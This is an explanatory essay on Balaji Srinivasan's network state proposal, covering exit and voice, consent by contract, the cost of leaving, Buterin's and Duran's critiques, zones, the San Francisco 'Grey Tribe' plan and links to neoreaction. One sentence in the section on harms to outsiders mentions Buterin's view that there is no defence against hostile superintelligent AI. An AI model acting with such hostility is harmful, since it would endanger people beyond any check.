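# Balaji Srinivasan's Network State and the Argument over Tech Exit from Democratic States

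## What is a network state, and how is one supposed to be built?

The investor Balaji Srinivasan defines a network state as an online community that has bought land in scattered places and won diplomatic recognition, meaning that at least one existing government accepts it as a legitimate state. No community has met this definition. Srinivasan published the plan in his 2022 book *The Network State: How to Start a New Country*. The plan reflects a broader view, often called tech exit, that people who work in technology should leave their political systems, or build around them, instead of trying to reform them. Supporters see it as a voluntary experiment with new kinds of government, while critics see it as a way for rich people to escape democracy or replace it.

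Srinivasan made his career in medicine and finance, two heavily regulated fields that recur in his book. He co-founded the genetic testing company Counsyl in 2007, became a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in 2013, and was the first chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase from 2018 to 2019. He gave up his US citizenship in 2023 and now calls himself a citizen of Singapore.

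### Exit and voice

Srinivasan's central distinction, between exit and voice, comes from the economist Albert Hirschman. His 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* describes how people respond when a firm, an organisation or a state gets worse. They can exit, by leaving or switching to a competitor, or use voice, by complaining, voting or otherwise trying to change things from within. People who feel loyal to an organisation will put up with more before they leave.

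In October 2013 Srinivasan applied this to the United States in *Silicon Valley's Ultimate Exit*, a talk at the Startup School of Y Combinator, a firm that invests in very young companies. The Reason article *Tech Should Make It Easier To Escape Government Control* identified the vocabulary as Hirschman's. Srinivasan asked whether the United States had become the Microsoft of nations. He said Larry Page and Sergey Brin could never have reformed Microsoft by joining its 26,000 employees, so they founded Google, which gave Microsoft a rival to imitate. He also said his father had left India because no vote could have changed the country within his lifetime.

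The proposal was to "build an opt-in society, ultimately outside the US, run by technology". Such a society would show what rule by Silicon Valley looked like without affecting anyone who preferred the "Paper Belt", his name for the older centres of power in Boston, New York, Los Angeles and Washington. His idea of exit was broader than Hirschman's, in which an unhappy customer switches to an existing competitor. It included creating the alternative, as well as acts as small as reading Reddit instead of watching television. At that stage he still presented exit as a way to strengthen voice, since a country could copy whatever worked in the places people left for. In a later essay, also called *The Network State*, he described his imagined country as "a polity that prizes exit above voice".

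Estonia provided a near precedent. In December 2014 its government began to offer e-residency, a digital identity that lets foreigners use Estonian state services online and run companies there. According to Estonian World, the first three holders were the journalist Edward Lucas and the American investors Steve Jurvetson and Tim Draper. Srinivasan received his e-residency card in 2015, and the programme's website describes him as one of the very first holders. That year he and Estonia's president, Toomas Hendrik Ilves, were the main speakers at a symposium on digital identity in the Estonian parliament, according to Friends of Estonia, which organised the event.

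The resemblance is limited. ERR News reported in *Journalist Edward Lucas becomes the 1st Estonian e-resident* that the card does not give its holder the rights of a citizen and that the state can withdraw it. Srinivasan also wants an online population to form first and then acquire a state, whereas Estonia was already an established state when it sought people online.

### From online group to archipelago

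Srinivasan insists that nobody can found a network state directly. In *On Network States*, the main chapter of *The Network State*, he compares recognition to a stock-exchange listing. An entrepreneur founds a startup and hopes it will one day be big enough to list on Nasdaq. Similarly, a would-be founder of a network state starts with a *startup society*, an online community with larger ambitions, which may grow into a *network union*, then a *network archipelago* and finally a network state. His slogan for this order, in *The Network State in One Thousand Words*, is "cloud first, land last".

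Anyone may start a startup society, but admission is selective. Applicants might have to show in writing that they share its values, or contribute time and work, and money alone should not buy a place. Members share what Srinivasan calls a moral innovation, a principle that they think is good and the rest of the world thinks is bad, or the reverse. In *The One Commandment*, another chapter of the book, he advises founders to pick exactly one. A society that changes a single rule can copy everything else from the country around it, and it may attract people who care enough about that rule to move there. He also thinks shared conviction makes a community last, and cites the historian Paul Johnson's observation that religious colonies in America survived winters that wiped out commercial ones. Virginia fits this claim poorly, because it was founded by a trading company and survived after the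 company was gone.

The society also needs a recognised founder, whom members accept by joining. Srinivasan argues that a young community has to make some decisions on which its members will never agree, and that a leader can give power away later far more easily than gain it. If the founder governs badly, members can leave.

The startup society becomes a network union once its members act together. The union is still wholly online, but it has a leader, a purpose and regular tasks, and it is meant to give members practice in cooperating before anything expensive depends on it. Srinivasan's example is a guild for people who fear public shaming on social media. Almost all of the time, its members would find one another work and promote one another's projects. If a crowd attacked a member, the guild would look into what the person had done, then either defend them in public or quietly arrange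 a new job. A society with this commandment needs no land. Srinivasan accepts in a note to *The Network State* that many startup societies could meet their aims without seeking recognition.

Members then begin to meet in person for increasingly long periods, while building an internal economy on a cryptocurrency. This is digital money recorded on a blockchain, a ledger copied across many computers. Srinivasan wants the ledger to perform the functions of a civil service as well as a bank, holding property registers, birth and marriage certificates, and members' logins. He argues that a network state needs its own currency to be sovereign because governments have learned to use the banking system as a weapon, citing examples such as the freezing of Canadian truckers' funds.

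The union next raises money from its members to buy scattered flats, houses, shops and perhaps whole small towns, and links them through the internet into a network archipelago. Physical space lets people do what they cannot do online, such as raise families or keep sugar out of an entire neighbourhood, which is the commandment of the book's imaginary "Keto Kosher" society. It also makes outsiders take the community seriously. Srinivasan sees the scattering as a defence too, because an invader would have to pursue a thousand flats through many jurisdictions instead of attacking one place, as it could with a city state. For the same reason, the capital is virtual, an online meeting place that members would eventually enter in virtual reality.

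Inside these properties, the community governs through a *social smart contract*, a digital agreement that gives the administrators limited power over each member's accounts and access. A member who misbehaved might face an online trial, after which the administrators could freeze a deposit and block the person from opening any door with a smart lock. They could not deal with physical crimes such as burglary or murder, which Srinivasan leaves to the police of the surrounding country "for a long time", until recognition allows a network state to take on the job. He expects that by then autonomous robots and drones will do much of the policing, and officers will direct them from a keyboard.

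### Counting the population

The society publishes a running census of its people, income and property on a blockchain to persuade a government that it is worth recognising. Srinivasan sees that it would have a strong motive to inflate the figures, and he wants outsiders to be able to check the sums. The hard part is getting true information onto the ledger, because a blockchain can make an entry very difficult to alter but cannot establish that a flat exists or that a salary was paid. Srinivasan's remedy is to combine several sources statistically, so that the errors of one matter less. This works when the sources err independently, but much less well when they all depend on a community that wants the total to be high.

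How large is large enough? Srinivasan sets no threshold, but he says that a society of 100,000 people, with over $10 billion of annual income and 10 million square metres of land, would start to deserve recognition. Division gives

$$\frac{\$10{,}000{,}000{,}000}{100{,}000}=\$100{,}000 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{10{,}000{,}000\ \text{m}^2}{100{,}000}=100\ \text{m}^2$$

for each person. The income figure is an average over everyone, children included, so the typical earner would have to make a good deal more than $100,000. This would be a small and very prosperous population. The land amounts to ten square kilometres in all, and 100 square metres is roughly the floor area of a family flat. Since the census adds up what members own, the national territory in this example could consist of little besides their homes. The $10 billion, likewise, is what the members earn, and no government could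 spend it without first taxing them.

The book's other figures are only loosely consistent. In the same chapter, Srinivasan imagines 10,000 residents with $1 billion in income and the same 10 million square metres, which keeps income at $100,000 a head but gives each person ten times as much land. *The Network State in One Essay* describes a society of five million people with "billions" in income, but even $10 billion would come to only $2,000 each.

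Srinivasan supports these illustrations by comparing online communities with existing countries. By his count, 20% of the 193 UN-recognised states have fewer than a million people, and 55% have fewer than ten million. Luxembourg has about 615,000. Online communities routinely exceed such numbers, so he does not think it absurd that one could grow to the size of a country. But Luxembourg is a state because its government controls a territory, and an online community does not gain that by having many members.

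### Why recognition matters

Srinivasan thinks that libertarians, otherwise his natural audience, underrate diplomatic recognition. Without it, he writes, any government can invade a community and other governments won't care. The community also cannot sign trade or passport agreements, borrow on government debt markets or write regulations that anyone else has to respect. He thinks this is why micronations fail, meaning the tiny countries that people declare on offshore platforms or disputed land.

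He describes recognition as a "non-binding commitment to not invade". Once recognised, the society could make law on its own land without fear of invasion by the government that had recognised it. That is a modest promise, since it comes from only one government, which could go back on it.

The first country to recognise a network state would be the "bootstrap recognizer". Srinivasan's model is El Salvador, which made Bitcoin legal tender in 2021, after the currency had grown for years without official approval. The comparison overlooks that a government accepting a new state on its soil gives up some authority over that territory, which accepting a new currency doesn't require. He also expects the first recogniser to have many citizens who have already mentally transferred their allegiance to the network state, which might give it more reason than most countries to refuse.

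Srinivasan sometimes uses "recognition" to mean something less than statehood. The hardest of his imaginary societies would let adults buy or sell any medical product without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator. He suggests it could succeed with the backing of Malta's regulator, or of an American state governor who declined to enforce FDA rules. A governor cannot give a new country international recognition, but could perhaps offer something closer to a *zone*, a territory inside a country that a government exempts from some of its ordinary laws or taxes. A zone is far easier to obtain than sovereignty, and it would be enough for many societies founded on a single rule.

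### Why not reform an existing country?

Srinivasan's basic reason for starting new countries is that people want a clean slate. They buy empty land and found new companies because starting again is easier than changing what exists. He thinks the same is true of countries, just as creating Bitcoin was easier than reforming the US central bank. He also argues that some technologies, especially treatments to extend life, need places where people may knowingly accept more risk than current law allows. He considers six other ways to start a country and sets them all aside. He finds elections too crowded, revolutions and wars too bloody, and micronations too trivial, and he thinks the technology for permanent settlement at sea or in space is not ready. In *Cory Levy and Balaji on Where Talent Should Go* (2025), an episode of The Network State Podcast, he still argued that the American system cannot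 be reformed.

Srinivasan also argues in the book that the United States and China are each drawing the power of their technology companies into something like a single control panel, from which officials can watch, silence or cut off anyone. They can freeze a person's Google account in territory under American influence, or a WeChat account in China. This affects people far outside either country who never consented to either government.

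Srinivasan thinks the control panel is here to stay, and that every legitimate state will need one. The administrators of a network state would themselves have *root access*, a term for full control of a computer system, which he extends to the systems that run a society. He imagines money, doors, farms, factories and drones all controlled from one computer. Encryption would keep foreign governments out of it, and members who disliked how the administrators used it could leave with their digital property. His case against existing states therefore rests less on how much power they hold than on whether the people under it chose to be there.

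### What existing governments would have to allow

In most democracies, ordinary law allows an online group to choose a leader, organise its members and help them find work. The group becomes much more dependent on governments when it buys land, because the host country registers the purchase, taxes the owner, decides which foreigners may live there and sends the police when something goes wrong.

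The economist Arnold Kling, in *Balaji-land*, illustrates the difficulty with his own house in Silver Spring, Maryland. If he joined a network state, he would still owe tax to the county, the state and the US Treasury. His neighbours would still expect him to help pay for the roads and the playground, and to obey the rule against shops on a residential street, even though he had signed a contract with people elsewhere. Any exemption would have to come from a government that now has authority over him, and Kling finds that Srinivasan does not explain how to get one. Without such exemptions, he writes, a network state is an international club or "corporate loyalty program". Kling nonetheless admires much of the book and shares its interest in competition between governments.

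The scattering of the territory makes Srinivasan's problem worse. A thousand properties in fifty countries are subject to fifty sets of national law, though they may be hard to invade. Recognition by one of those countries would change nothing for a member whose flat is in another.

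## Can the right to leave replace the right to vote?

Srinivasan thinks a government needs the consent of its people but doesn't need to hold elections. His argument in *The Network State* has four steps:

1. A government is legitimate if the people it governs have consented to it.
2. Members of a startup society consent by signing its social smart contract.
3. Their consent stays genuine because they can leave at any time and have many other societies to choose from.
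4. So any form of government they accept is legitimate, including rule by a single founder.

Srinivasan contrasts two ways for a society to settle its laws. In a "51% democracy", 51% of the people can outvote the other 49%. In a "100% democracy", everyone has chosen to move in and can move out again. The 100% figure counts everyone who hasn't left as consenting, so a member who hates a new rule but can't face moving counts the same as one who loves it, whereas an election would at least record the objection.

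Srinivasan takes the car company Ford as his model. He argues that people who buy Fords don't care whether the chief executive or a committee runs the firm. Employees are under the chief executive's authority, but they agreed to it when they signed their contracts, and they can resign. He admits that this reasoning works only when people can opt out of a company completely. Google is so hard to avoid that people might reasonably want a say in how it is run, but he sets it aside as an edge case.

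A network state could easily be closer to Google than to Ford in how hard it is to avoid. Someone who resigns from Ford keeps a home, a passport and a vote, and can still take the company to court, while leaving a mature network state might mean losing a home, a job and most of one's friends at once. Even a network state far smaller than Google could be much harder for its members to avoid than Google is.

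Srinivasan also asks what happens if a member withdraws consent just before a punishment. If she can leave with everything she owns, the society can't enforce its rules against her. His answer is the deposit that administrators can freeze. The society then enforces its rules by making it expensive to leave, although the argument for its legitimacy depends on members being able to leave easily.

### Who controls the controllers?

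A founder or chief executive and a team of engineers would govern a network state. They would write its laws as computer code specifying what is mandatory, encouraged, discouraged and forbidden. "Impartial servers" would interpret these laws, and cryptography would enforce them. But a server is impartial only in that it applies the code it is given, which the founder's engineers would write.

The same team would have root access to the society's systems, including its members' messages, and Srinivasan relies on private keys and exit to check this power. A private key is a secret number that gives its holder control of a digital account. The government's keys defend against foreign states but don't protect members from their own administrators. A member's keys would protect money she holds on a public blockchain such as Bitcoin, but not a deposit she had already handed over, and they wouldn't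 open a door after the administrators had locked her out. Kling has a more basic reason for doubt, which is that governments have so far protected property better than software has.

That leaves exit as the main check on a founder's power. Srinivasan mentions "electoral votes of no confidence", but under his theory a founder whose members had consented would not have to hold them.

Automated policing would make exit a weaker check on a founder's power. Rulers have always needed people to carry out their orders, and soldiers and police officers sometimes refuse, for instance when told to fire on a crowd. A founder who could control drones and locks directly would need the cooperation of only a few engineers. A recognised society might also replace the host country's police, so a member could lose outside protection just as her government became more powerful.

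The best reply is that if a network state consists of flats scattered through other countries' cities, a member who walks out of the front door is on a foreign street, where the founder has no authority. This protects someone in a single flat well, but gives less protection to someone in one of the small towns that Srinivasan hopes societies will eventually buy.

### What leaving costs

In *We need network societies, not network states*, Siddarth, Weyl and Slaughter argue that exit is asymmetric in Srinivasan's proposal. They say he insists on an absolute right to leave existing countries but gives the rulers of the new states control over the property of anyone who might want to leave.

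A simple model shows why this matters. Let *S* be how much better life in the society is for a member than life in the next best place, measured in money. Let *C* be her cost of moving there, and *L* the total loss that she expects her rulers to impose on her if she stays. She will stay as long as

$$L \le S + C.$$

Competition between societies reduces *S*. If another society offers an equally good life, *S* is zero, and her rulers can impose losses on her up to *C*. Adding more societies doesn't lower that limit unless it also makes moving easier.

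Suppose, purely for illustration, that a member forfeits a $5,000 deposit if she leaves. Her home cost $200,000 but would fetch only $170,000 in a quick sale, because few outsiders want to live under the society's rules. Her visa depends on her membership, so she would also have to change countries, at a cost of $15,000 in moving expenses and lost pay. Then

$$C = \$5{,}000 + \$30{,}000 + \$15{,}000 = \$50{,}000.$$

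If she discounts the future at 5% a year, a permanent new charge of $2,500 a year is equivalent to losing $50,000 today. Leaving would cost her the same amount, so she would just about put up with the charge. Her neighbour rents, has paid no deposit and holds a passport that lets him live almost anywhere. He might be able to leave for $2,000, in which case he would put up with no more than $100 a year.

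A founder who had to charge everyone the same amount would lose the renter at $2,500, and might keep the charge low to avoid this. People who can leave easily would then partly protect those who can't. But with root access to individual accounts, the founder could easily charge each member a different amount. The founder could also raise *C* later by demanding larger deposits or restricting who may buy a home.

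Srinivasan replies that an oppressive society would lose members or fail to attract them. That risk should restrain a founder who is still recruiting and hoping for recognition, but less so once growth no longer matters. A well-written contract could help too, by fixing the deposit in advance and guaranteeing its return. The society could also promise to buy back homes and let visas outlast membership. These protections would be valuable, but members would need a way to enforce them against the people who run the system.

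Existing countries are usually even more expensive to leave than a network state would be, and many of them don't hold free elections. A society with a real right of exit would clearly be better than a dictatorship. It is harder for Srinivasan to show that it would be better than a democracy, whose citizens can usually leave and also have votes and courts to protect them if they stay.

Easy exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* gives the example of Nigeria's state railway, which stayed bad even though customers could send their goods by lorry. The customers most likely to complain had switched to lorries, and public money protected the railway from the loss of their business. A founder might likewise be glad to see the most active critics go, leaving behind people who are content and people who can't afford to move. But Hirschman also thought that complaints carry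 more weight when the people making them might leave. Exit and voice can therefore strengthen each other, but only if members have an effective way to complain.

Members could also leave together, as Srinivasan suggests, and keep their friends and business partners. This would remove one of the largest obstacles to leaving. But a group first has to discuss its grievances and agree on where to go, which is itself a use of voice. In a network state, the administrators would have root access to the group's messages.

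### The case for trying it anyway

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, is a sympathetic critic of the plan. In 2023 he organised Zuzalu, a two-month "popup city" of about 200 people in Montenegro. He writes in *Let a thousand societies bloom* (2025) that such popups often lose interest in new forms of government, because anyone who dislikes how one is run can start another. One successor, Vitalia, split in two. This fits Srinivasan's model well, since people who have no home to sell and are staying only a few weeks have little need for a vote. Buterin now wants such communities to set up permanent sites, and expects they will eventually have to return to the question of how to make decisions together.

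He argues for experiment on pluralist grounds. When people disagree about how to live, he would like both ways of life to exist somewhere so that people can choose between them. He thinks someone with a radical idea should have to build something small and persuade volunteers to come, which exposes bad ideas early and limits their damage. He considers this much safer than letting that person try the idea on a whole country.

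He would like to see compulsory insurance tested as a replacement for much regulation. A person could do something risky without official permission if an insurer had agreed to pay the fines and compensate any victims. Insurers would then have a reason to set sensible safety rules. Nobody knows how well this would work at scale, and a small zone is a reasonable place to find out.

Buterin only partly agrees with Srinivasan, as he explains in *What do I think about network states?* (2022). He accepts that concentrating power in a founder may be useful at the start, but finds it "terrifying" in something very large. Srinivasan's definition of a network state requires a recognised founder and includes no route to wider participation. Buterin wants members' influence to grow automatically as the society grows. He also rejects coin voting, which gives more votes to people who hold more of a society's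 cryptocurrency, because it puts the rich in charge.

Próspera, a privately run zone in Honduras, has a rule of roughly this kind. Once it has 100,000 residents, a simple majority of them can rewrite the charter or remove the company that runs it. Buterin would prefer something more gradual than this all-or-nothing power. In *Let a thousand societies bloom*, he put the population at about 100, so the threshold is very far off.

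### People who never signed

Consent is hardest to claim for children. Siddarth and colleagues point out that children may grow up not wanting to live by the commandment their parents chose. In Srinivasan's defence, nobody consents to being born in France or India either, and a network state could ask its children to sign its social contract at 18. But French citizens can vote at that age. In a society without elections, 18-year-olds could only sign or leave, and most have little money to move.

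Poor adults have a similar problem. Buterin finds exit attractive as a way to protect human rights, since people who flee persecution together can keep their community, and nobody has to invade or impose sanctions. But he says other countries won't let them in. Most Rohingya, a persecuted minority in Myanmar, can't enter the United States or Europe, he points out, while a multimillionaire can buy a second passport. Buterin doesn't think network states solve this, and he sees political action to loosen immigration laws as the only option.

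He later suggested a partial remedy in *Let a thousand societies bloom*. Zones could judge applicants by their work history, education and personal references instead of their nationality. This would help a talented engineer with a weak passport, but probably not most refugees.

People who live near a network state may be harmed by it. They can't protect themselves by leaving a society they never joined, and its members can't consent for them. Buterin proposes giving them a say in how it is run, for example by reserving 20% of votes for randomly chosen residents of the host city or country. This is one of the better answers to the objection, though it implies that the members' consent isn't enough.

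The harm can also spread far beyond the neighbourhood. A laboratory that escapes strict rules might release a dangerous virus, and Buterin accepts that better air filters and faster vaccines could not deal with every such risk. He says there would be no defence against hostile superintelligent AI, for example. He therefore wants governments to keep some power to act together, so a network state's sovereignty could not be absolute.

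Defence raises the same problem. Buterin quotes the economist Noah Smith, who argues that rich cryptocurrency investors who moved to Singapore or Puerto Rico still depended on well-run states. If free societies teach people to leave when things go wrong, while dictatorships demand loyalty, the dictatorships may win. Srinivasan suggests that encryption could complement or even replace an army. Although encryption can protect a bank balance, it can't stop soldiers from occupying a building. A better reply is that a society that pays tax to its host countries helps fund their armies, though this would no longer be true if it won an exemption from those taxes.

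### Do zones escape democracy?

The historian Quinn Slobodian extends the objection beyond network states in *Crack-Up Capitalism* (2023). He argues that recent capitalism has depended on breaking national territory into zones as well as on joining countries through trade. According to Denvir's summary of the book in *The Libertarians Who Dream of a World Without Democracy* (2024), these zones free investors from the normal constraints of popular sovereignty. They also inspired radical libertarians who hoped to replace democratic government with private contracts.

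Slobodian devotes a chapter largely to Srinivasan, and says in McAteer's *A conversation with Quinn Slobodian* that Srinivasan has explained tech libertarians' ideology perhaps more cogently than anyone else. They see the internet as a new frontier where people can settle now that the American West is full.

The dispute over Próspera provides some support for Slobodian's thesis. After Hondurans elected a president who tried to shut the zone down in 2022, its backers brought a large claim under a Central American trade agreement. Few investors would build anything without some protection against sudden changes in the law. But such protection also makes it expensive for voters to close the zone, even though the great majority of them never agreed to it.

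Fredona and Reinert (2024), in *In the Zone*, admire the book but think it too loosely connects the story of a small group of radicals with that of thousands of zones that governments created for many different reasons, often to promote exports. In the 18 countries with the most zones, public bodies manage 2,218 of the 3,731 zones (59%), private firms manage 1,047, and public-private partnerships manage the rest.

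These totals depend heavily on China, where public bodies manage 1,286 of the 1,306 zones. Without China, the public share falls to 38%, and private managers run 43%, mostly in the Philippines. But a private manager may just run an industrial estate under national law, so even these figures don't show that investors are escaping the state. Slobodian largely agrees. He told McAteer that zones are mostly instruments of states, and that it would be a misreading to think they have undermined state sovereignty around the world.

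Voters may lose control even if governments keep it, because a government can use a zone to bypass its own public. India is an example of both the danger and a possible remedy. According to Fredona and Reinert, the state forced farmers off their land to make room for zones and sometimes brutally repressed those who protested. Under democratic pressure, it eventually passed a law that required more transparency and fairer compensation. The farmers did not want to leave, so a right of exit would have helped them little.

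### Keeping the network without the state

Some critics want to keep online communities but drop the aim of sovereignty. Siddarth and colleagues propose a "network society", in which people belong to many overlapping communities and help govern each of them. These communities would use digital tools to reach agreement in large groups and to raise money for shared projects by matching small donations. The proposal keeps voice central, but it offers little to someone whose government ignores whatever the group agrees on. Siddarth and colleagues also exaggerate their distance from Srinivasan. They describe him as wanting each person to have a single identity, but he says people could belong to several network states at once.

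A "network nation" is closer to his plan. De Filippi and Beer, in *Reclaiming Sovereignty in the Digital Age*, use the term for a community spread across many countries that governs its own affairs and claims no territory. It would seek "functional sovereignty", the ability to run particular services with little outside interference. The Network Nations Alliance, which develops the idea, lists identity, currency and social security among the possible services. Members could leave at any time, as in a network state, but they would also help govern the community. Randomly selected juries might settle disputes, for example, and elected stewards might represent the community for a limited term.

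This would remove much of the danger in the cost-of-leaving model. A member who left would normally keep her passport, her right to live where she does and her vote in national elections. But a network nation couldn't exempt anyone from drug regulation or building codes, so it would lack some of what Srinivasan most wants. Its internal politics might also not be very equal. De Filippi and Beer would give more influence to people who contribute more work, which favours those with time to spare, and somebody would have to decide which work counts.

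## Is the project peaceful exit or a bid to take over existing governments?

In *The Network State*, Srinivasan proposes that people who dislike their government leave it alone and build a new society elsewhere. But in September 2023, a year after the book came out, he said that technology workers should take control of San Francisco and push their political opponents out. Critics think this second proposal shows what he really wants, while his defenders can point to the book's plan for leaving peacefully.

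### The Grey Tribe

The blogger Scott Alexander introduced the term "Grey Tribe" in his 2014 essay *I Can Tolerate Anything Except the Outgroup*. He divided Americans into a liberal Blue Tribe and a conservative Red Tribe, which differed as much in tastes and habits as in votes. He also described a much smaller Grey group that held libertarian views and liked blogs, but he thought that for most purposes it belonged with the Blues.

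Srinivasan turned this loose description into a political faction with members, shirts and territory. He presented it in two episodes of the technology podcast Moment of Zen. A listener, artlu99 (2023), reviewed the first episode on 10 September in *My reactions to Balaji on MoZ E40* and was waiting for the second. Some accounts date the proposal to 2024, when the journalist Gil Duran made it widely known with *The Tech Baron Seeking to Purge San Francisco of “Blues”* in The New Republic.

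Duran published the longest extracts in *Cool Gray City of Tech Authoritarians*, in his newsletter The Nerd Reich. They begin with private property. If the Grey tribe owned every building on a block, a single electronic pass could open all of them, and only members would get one. Srinivasan called this "already legal and already practical, under current law". Members would wear grey shirts with technology logos and nod to one another in the street. They would then "take back" whole streets and neighbourhoods. Republicans would be welcome there, but Blues would not, and the Greys would show films about "Blue abuses".

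He also wanted an alliance with the police. Greys would hold a weekly banquet for sympathetic officers, and technology companies would give the officers' relatives jobs in security. To identify sympathizers, the Greys might ask whether an officer had wanted to remove the giant X sign that Elon Musk put on Twitter's headquarters in 2023 in breach of the building code. They could pay officers who sided with the Blues to retire, and bring in hundreds of "Gray loyalist policemen". Srinivasan imagined police and drones joining 50,000 people in a "Gray Pride" parade. He thought total control of the city might even allow the Greys to "secede effectively".

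He explained why a city was worth capturing. He put San Francisco's annual budget at $12 billion and called the mayor and supervisors, who form the city's legislature, "political billionaires". There are eleven supervisors, so with the mayor the average is

$$\frac{\$12\text{ billion}}{12}=\$1\text{ billion}$$

each per year. This exaggerates their power, since they have to agree on the budget and much of it pays for existing staff and services. But it does identify an advantage of taking over a government. A startup society has to raise all its money from its members, whereas whoever wins San Francisco's elections gets an existing tax base.

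The most notorious line in the extracts is "push out all Blues". Srinivasan said the Greys should do this "just as Blues ethnically cleanse me out of San Francisco", so he was using "ethnically cleanse" to describe what he felt Blues had done to him. Duran's newsletter obscured this by putting the phrase in a heading about the plan for Blues. The context helps Srinivasan only a little, because he was recommending that Greys treat Blues the same way. The extracts contain no call for violence.

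Srinivasan described his aim as "something like tech Zionism", after comparing his movement with those of Abraham, Jesus, the Mormon founder Joseph Smith, Theodor Herzl and Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew. Herzl organised a scattered people in the 1890s, half a century before they had a state, so the analogy fits the book's slogan of "cloud first, land last". But other people already lived on the land the Zionists wanted. In the book, members buy scattered properties, which largely avoids that problem. The San Francisco proposal raises it again because people already live in the city.

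Duran chose the extracts, and he may well have left out jokes or qualifications from the four-hour conversation. His two articles also transcribe the line about pushing out Blues slightly differently, but with the same meaning. The podcast's show notes, in Moment of Zen's *Balaji on How the Tech Tribe Can Save Our Cities*, confirm the subject. They list segments on beating Blue for control of cities, the parade and "winning the police", which together with related topics fill most of the last hour. They also describe the conversation as "unfiltered" and an early draft for an essay. It is fair to treat these ideas as something Srinivasan was seriously considering, but not as a finished programme.

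### Duran's case

Duran has made the fullest argument that the network state is a plan to capture existing governments. He previously ran communications for leading Democrats, including Dianne Feinstein and Kamala Harris, according to Depth Perception. His 2024 article starts with the podcast, which he reads as a statement of what the movement would do with power. He connects it to Garry Tan, the chief executive of Y Combinator, who was campaigning against progressives in San Francisco.

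In August 2022 Tan wrote that he believed Y Combinator was "a prototype model" for what Srinivasan meant by a network state. In October 2023 he joined Srinivasan for an interview at the first Network State Conference and, by Duran's account, presented his San Francisco campaign as part of the movement. Duran adds that Srinivasan recommends that people who would rather not build a new city use elections to seize an existing government, and concludes that Tan was following this advice.

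Duran thinks Srinivasan and Tan both want to weaken journalists, the people best placed to warn voters about them. In his book, Srinivasan attacks The New York Times as the voice of a ruling class, and he wants technology companies to build "parallel" media. Tan has accused San Francisco's newspapers of protecting corrupt politicians. In January 2024 Tan also posted a message wishing a slow death on progressive politicians, and later apologised.

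Duran extended the argument to the whole country in his August 2026 book, *The Nerd Reich: Silicon Valley Fascism and the War on Democracy*. He said in KQED's *Do Silicon Valley Billionaires Want to End Democracy?* (2026) that rich technologists have invested in Donald Trump because Trump can break the American system. He gives the investor Peter Thiel a central role, as a patron of both Vice President JD Vance and the neoreactionary writer Curtis Yarvin. In Duran's account, supporters of the network state can buy land and found a country, or use their money to take over an existing government.

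Tan's posts and his appearance at the conference are documented, but the claim that he shares the aims Srinivasan described on the podcast is an inference. Duran's article reports no attempt by Tan to vet police officers or close a district to Democrats. Tan calls his politics moderate, and a New York Times profile described him as a "middle-of-the-road" Democrat, though Duran regards the profile as a whitewash. The podcast's show notes mention Tan in a segment on people who "respond to Blue or reform it from within", a description that could fit many local politicians.

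In KQED's *‘Nerd Reich’ Author Gil Duran on the Tech Authoritarian Movement*, Duran said network state supporters use "voice" to mean taking over existing institutions with money and influence. But voice in Hirschman's sense includes ordinary campaigning. In the San Francisco recall elections of 2022, which first drew Duran to the subject, voters decided whether to remove officials, even though rich donors helped pay for the recalls. The money is a reasonable concern, as it is in much of American politics. A government that chose its police for political loyalty would be far more dangerous, because it could make itself hard to vote out.

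Duran's book *The Nerd Reich* has similar strengths and weaknesses. One reviewer quoted by Book Marks found little original reporting in it but valued the way Duran assembled other people's. In a passage quoted by China Heritage, Duran calls his work largely a survey of what technology billionaires have been reading and thinking. Such a survey is good evidence that certain ideas are popular among powerful people, but weaker evidence that those people are carrying out a common plan.

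### How close is Srinivasan to neoreaction?

Neoreaction, also called the Dark Enlightenment, is an anti-democratic movement that began in the late 2000s. Its founders were the philosopher Nick Land and Yarvin, a programmer who blogged as Mencius Moldbug. Yarvin argued that democracy had failed and that companies should run countries.

Yarvin's "Patchwork" proposal would replace existing governments with tens or hundreds of thousands of small corporate states. He summarized the design as "all 'exit,' no 'voice'", in a line quoted by the anarchist writer Kevin Carson. An earlier passage, quoted by The Seasteading Institute, describes a republic "operated for the exclusive benefit of its shareholders".

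| | Yarvin's Patchwork | *The Network State* |
|---|---|---|
| Who rules? | A chief executive with total power, whom shareholders can dismiss | A founder, whom members accept by joining |
| Do residents vote? | No | Only if the society decides to hold elections |
| May residents leave? | Yes | Yes, and this is what makes the government legitimate |
| What happens to existing states? | Corporate states replace them | They survive, and some recognise the new societies |

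The two designs are similar on the first three points. Yarvin's ruler is easier to remove in one respect, because shareholders can dismiss a bad chief executive, while a network state's founder need not answer to any similar group. But residents of a Yarvin state are essentially customers of a business that other people own. Members of a network state apply to join because they share its moral purpose, so they should have more influence over a founder who still needs their help.

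Both systems depend on a right to leave that nobody outside them guarantees. Compact's *The Fantasy of the CEO Monarch* makes this objection to Yarvin. An owner or alliance with enough shares could rewrite a corporate state's constitution to stop its residents from leaving. The founder of a recognised network state might do something similar.

Yarvin's and Srinivasan's plans differ most in what happens to existing states. According to The Baffler's *The Moldbug Variations*, Yarvin openly acknowledges that his plan would require the forcible overthrow of the established order. In Srinivasan's book, new societies ask existing governments for recognition. The San Francisco proposal is closer to Yarvin's plan because the Greys would take over an existing government, though they would use votes, money and jobs rather than force.

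Duran told KQED that Srinivasan had repackaged Yarvin's Patchwork to make it more appealing to startup founders. The similarities are strong enough to make this plausible, but they could also come from shared influences. Smith and Burrows (2021) discuss Yarvin alongside Thiel and Patri Friedman, an advocate of settlements at sea, in *Software, Sovereignty and the Post-Neoliberal Politics of Exit*. Srinivasan openly acknowledges a different influence, the 1997 book *The Sovereign Individual* by James Dale Davidson and William Rees-Mogg. Buterin points out in *What do I think about network states?* that Srinivasan praises it repeatedly.

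Davidson and Rees-Mogg predicted that digital money and automation would break up nation states, and that a mobile elite would choose the governments that treated it best. Buterin thinks Srinivasan differs from them by giving much more weight to community and to goals other than money. This emphasis also separates Srinivasan's proposal from Yarvin's republic of shareholders.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Moldbug Sold Out*, Scott Alexander argues that Yarvin gave up his early speculation about new kinds of autocracy to support Trump's movement, and that the younger Yarvin would have feared that movement. Srinivasan was more critical of it in 2024. According to the episode description for Upstream's *Balaji Srinivasan on the Rise of the Tech Counter Elites*, he discussed why technology was at odds with "America First" and criticised the riot of 6 January 2021.

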